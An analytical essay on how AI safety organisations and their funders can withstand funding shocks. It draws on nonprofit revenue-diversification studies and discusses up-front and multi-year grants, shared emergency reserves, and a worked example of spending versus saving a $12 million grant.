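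Hung (2019) explains in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research* that reviews in this field usually express results as correlations. A correlation of 0.1, which researchers commonly call small, would account for only 1% of the variation between organisations.

Individual studies disagree much more sharply. *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues, 2017) found that organisations with at least four types of income were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one, though this may be because well-run organisations attract more types of income. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers 11,335 American nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and reports that varied income harmed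 their finances.

The most relevant evidence for a market shock is Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, a study of US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Before the 2008 recession, groups with more varied income had steadier revenue. During the recession and the three years after it, they had no clear advantage. Choi suggests this is because government grants, donations and fees tend to fall together in a recession. New sources of income also take years to develop, so a group can't add them once the crisis has started.

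When Choi counted only 2008 and 2009 as the recession, a one-unit rise in the diversification index reduced volatility by 0.156 percentage points in normal years, when average volatility was about 1%. The estimate for the recession was a 0.108-point increase, and Choi concludes that diversification made revenue less stable then. But judging by the equation, 0.108 may be the difference between the effect in the recession and the effect in normal years. If so, diversification still reduced volatility during the recession by 0.048 points, about a third as much as in normal years.

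These studies mostly count types of income, such as donations, fees and government grants, so an alignment group funded by ten foundations could count as having only one type. The research therefore provides little evidence on how much a second foundation helps when the first one fails. The benefit is considerable, because the second can keep paying. But if AI shares fall, donors with similar investments could all cut their grants, much as different types of income fell together in 2008.

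Extra funders also take up staff time. Hager and Hung judged the arguments for and against diversification to be about equally strong (*Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, Nonprofit Quarterly). Some grants don't cover the full cost of the work they require, so the group has to make up the difference from its other income. A small safety group may be better off with two or three large funders than with ten small ones, especially if one of the large funders made its money outside technology.

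### Earned income

Fees can keep a group going when grants fall, and Choi found them to be among the more stabilising kinds of income. But new ventures often lose money. Hung cites interviews with 41 nonprofits, about 70% of which were not making a profit from their businesses. Donors may also give less to a group that sells things. A later review by Hung combined 295 results from 25 studies and found that commercial income tended to displace donations. Nonprofit Quarterly gives the hypothetical example of a museum that makes $15 on a book but loses a $150 donation because the buyer feels he has already helped.

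A safety group could sell courses, software or tests of AI models. The most likely customers for tests are AI companies, which would have less to spend in an AI slump. A group that tests a company's models for a fee also has a reason not to upset the company. Selling courses or renting out event space creates less of a conflict of interest, but the fees may not cover the costs, as Lightcone found with its venue.

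### What funders can promise

Paying a grant up front protects the grantee if the funder later fails, as FTX did, or changes its mind. In late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still owed more than $550 million in grants it had approved. That is normal for a new foundation, but its grantees would be safer with the cash. The drawback of paying up front is that the funder can't withhold money if a project goes badly. It could instead put later instalments in an account run by an independent third party, which would release them unless the grantee broke agreed terms. Neither arrangement would fully protect a grantee from having to return money that came from a fraud.

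Multi-year grants let people plan, but only until the last year. A funder that decides on renewal at the end of the second year of a three-year grant gives its grantee twelve months' warning. Deciding early has few drawbacks and would avoid the kind of funding gap that drove junior staff out of American medical laboratories. However, long commitments leave a funder with less money for new applicants if its assets fall.

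An exit grant helps when a funder chooses to leave, but not when the funder collapses. It also has to be large enough to be useful. Open Philanthropy's exit grant to Lightcone would have covered only about six weeks of even Lightcone's later, much smaller budget. A grant worth nine to twelve months of the lost income would give most groups a fair chance to find another funder or help staff find other jobs.

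A funder can also cap its share of a grantee's budget, so that the grantee can survive if the funder leaves. None of the main AI safety funders appears to publish a fixed cap. A strict cap of half the budget would leave some of Coefficient's money unspent and could force a group to refuse money just after losing another donor. Starting the cap in a group's third year, with an exception for emergencies, would avoid most of these problems.

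Matching offers encourage grantees to find other donors without setting a limit. Coefficient Giving has occasionally matched other donors' gifts one to one for this purpose. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million to a prize for inspections between AI companies, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If they give $10 million, the prize reaches its maximum of $20 million.

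When other donors give less in a slump, a one-to-one match doubles a group's loss. Funders could promise to pay a minimum amount in a bad year even if the other donations don't arrive.

### Selling shares and keeping an emergency fund

Selling concentrated shares early is the most direct protection against a market shock. Suppose a foundation has $12 billion in AI and technology shares and gives away $1 billion a year. If it sells $3 billion and keeps the proceeds in safe bonds, it can pay three years of grants whatever happens to share prices. If the shares then halve, it loses $4.5 billion instead of $6 billion. If they double, it misses a gain of $3 billion.

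Donors hesitate to sell mainly because of that possible gain. But a foundation doesn't have to sell everything, and can sensibly start by selling enough to cover the grants it has already promised.

Emergency funds are useful mainly when one funder fails. The closest thing to an emergency fund is probably the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants. Manifund reports that about 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and that their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons lets some of its grantmakers pay at once and recover the money from the next round. Both are quick, but they mostly serve ordinary applicants, and their budgets could already be spent when a crisis comes. No funder in Manifund's bulletin describes a fund reserved for groups whose main funder has failed.

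Sharing a reserve can be much cheaper than having every group build its own. Suppose ten groups each spend $8 million a year and want six months' protection. Separate reserves would take $40 million. If no more than two groups lose their funding in the same year, a shared fund of $8 million would be enough, and the other $32 million could pay for research. But if a market crash cut off all ten, the fund would cover their spending for only about five weeks. The fund would also need an agreement to accept the failed funder's assessments, so that grantees didn't have to reapply from scratch as they did after FTX.

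### Companies and governments

No major AI company appears to publish both its safety headcount and its safety teams' computing budget every quarter. Publishing these figures would take little work, though companies might worry about revealing their plans to competitors. Disclosure would make cuts harder to hide, though it wouldn't prevent them. The headcounts would need a consistent definition of safety staff, or a company could inflate its figure by including ordinary product engineers.

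Outsiders could not enforce OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. A stronger commitment might give an outside institute a contractual right to a fixed share of the computing power a company uses each quarter. The company would lose some flexibility when chips are scarce, which is also when a safety team most needs the protection.

Money that companies have already paid into an independent fund, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, is safer than money they have only promised to spend internally, although a one-off payment eventually runs out.

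The UK has a multi-year budget for its AI Security Institute, but the American AI Forge programme still makes one-year awards. An agency that makes one-year awards could fund fewer projects but give each two or three years' money at the start. This would protect researchers from a missed funding round, though perhaps not from a new administration determined to cancel grants.

### Twelve million dollars, spent or partly saved

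A group that receives $12 million and pays $200,000 a year for each researcher, including overheads, could spend everything in one year, or spend $8 million and hold $4 million.

| | Spend $12M | Spend $8M, hold $4M |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the first year | 60 | 40 |
| If another $12M arrives, researchers in the second year | 60 | 60, with $4M still held, or 80 |
| Researcher-years over two years | 120 | 100, or 120 |
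| If no more money arrives | All 60 leave after a year | 40 stay for another six months |
| Researcher-years in total | 60 | 60 |

If the funding stops, both plans pay for the same amount of work, but the reserve keeps the group together for six more months, during which it may find a new funder. If the funding continues, the reserve delays 20 researcher-years of work for as long as the group keeps the money.

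Suppose a new funder would offer $8 million a year within those six months. The group with a reserve could keep its 40 researchers. The other group would have to hire 40 people again, and if they did half as much as experienced staff in their first year, it would lose 20 researcher-years. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the funding stops, and a 50% chance of a rescue if it does:

20% × 50% × 20 = 2 researcher-years

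The reserve therefore saves two researcher-years on average but delays 20 researcher-years' work by about a year. On these figures, holding the money is worthwhile if a year's delay reduces the work's value by less than 10%. Saving some of the money makes sense for someone who expects the work to be almost as useful in two years, but not for someone who thinks it will be nearly useless by then.

### Spend now or save?

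People who expect powerful AI soon have a strong case for spending quickly rather than keeping money in an endowment, because research that arrives after companies have released a dangerous system may come too late. In 2025 Coefficient Giving saw a "narrow window of opportunity" in which philanthropy could be especially effective. According to KSL, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to "spend faster". If Anthropic's staff and founders later give on a large scale, a dollar may also be worth more now than after the field has their money.

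The case for saving is partly that a research group that took years to build can be lost in a few months. Its staff know one another's work, and AI developers may trust it with access to their models. A replacement would have to earn that trust again. The expected Anthropic money could also shrink or go elsewhere. Finally, money might buy more research later, since better AI has already given safety researchers useful tools, according to Coefficient Giving.

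Much of the disagreement is about endowments, and the objections to them apply less to a modest reserve. Someone who expects dangerous systems in 2028 should be particularly worried about a funding gap in 2027, because there would be no time to rebuild a team. That person would find it hard to justify an endowment meant to last 50 years, but could justify holding six months of cash. Someone who expects slower progress can afford to save more, but not so much that promising researchers leave the field for lack of funding.

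The growth of 2026 makes a reserve more valuable, because a group that has just doubled in size has many new staff and few funders able to replace its largest grant. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders that opened in September, offers new organisations $200,000 to $2 million at first, then $2 million to $20 million, and eventually $20 million to $200 million or more. These steps let Coefficient test a group before paying for a large staff, but a group that reaches the last step will have a payroll that very few other donors could take over. Coefficient could reduce that risk by including a year's closing costs in each of its largest grants, even if this meant making slightly fewer of them.
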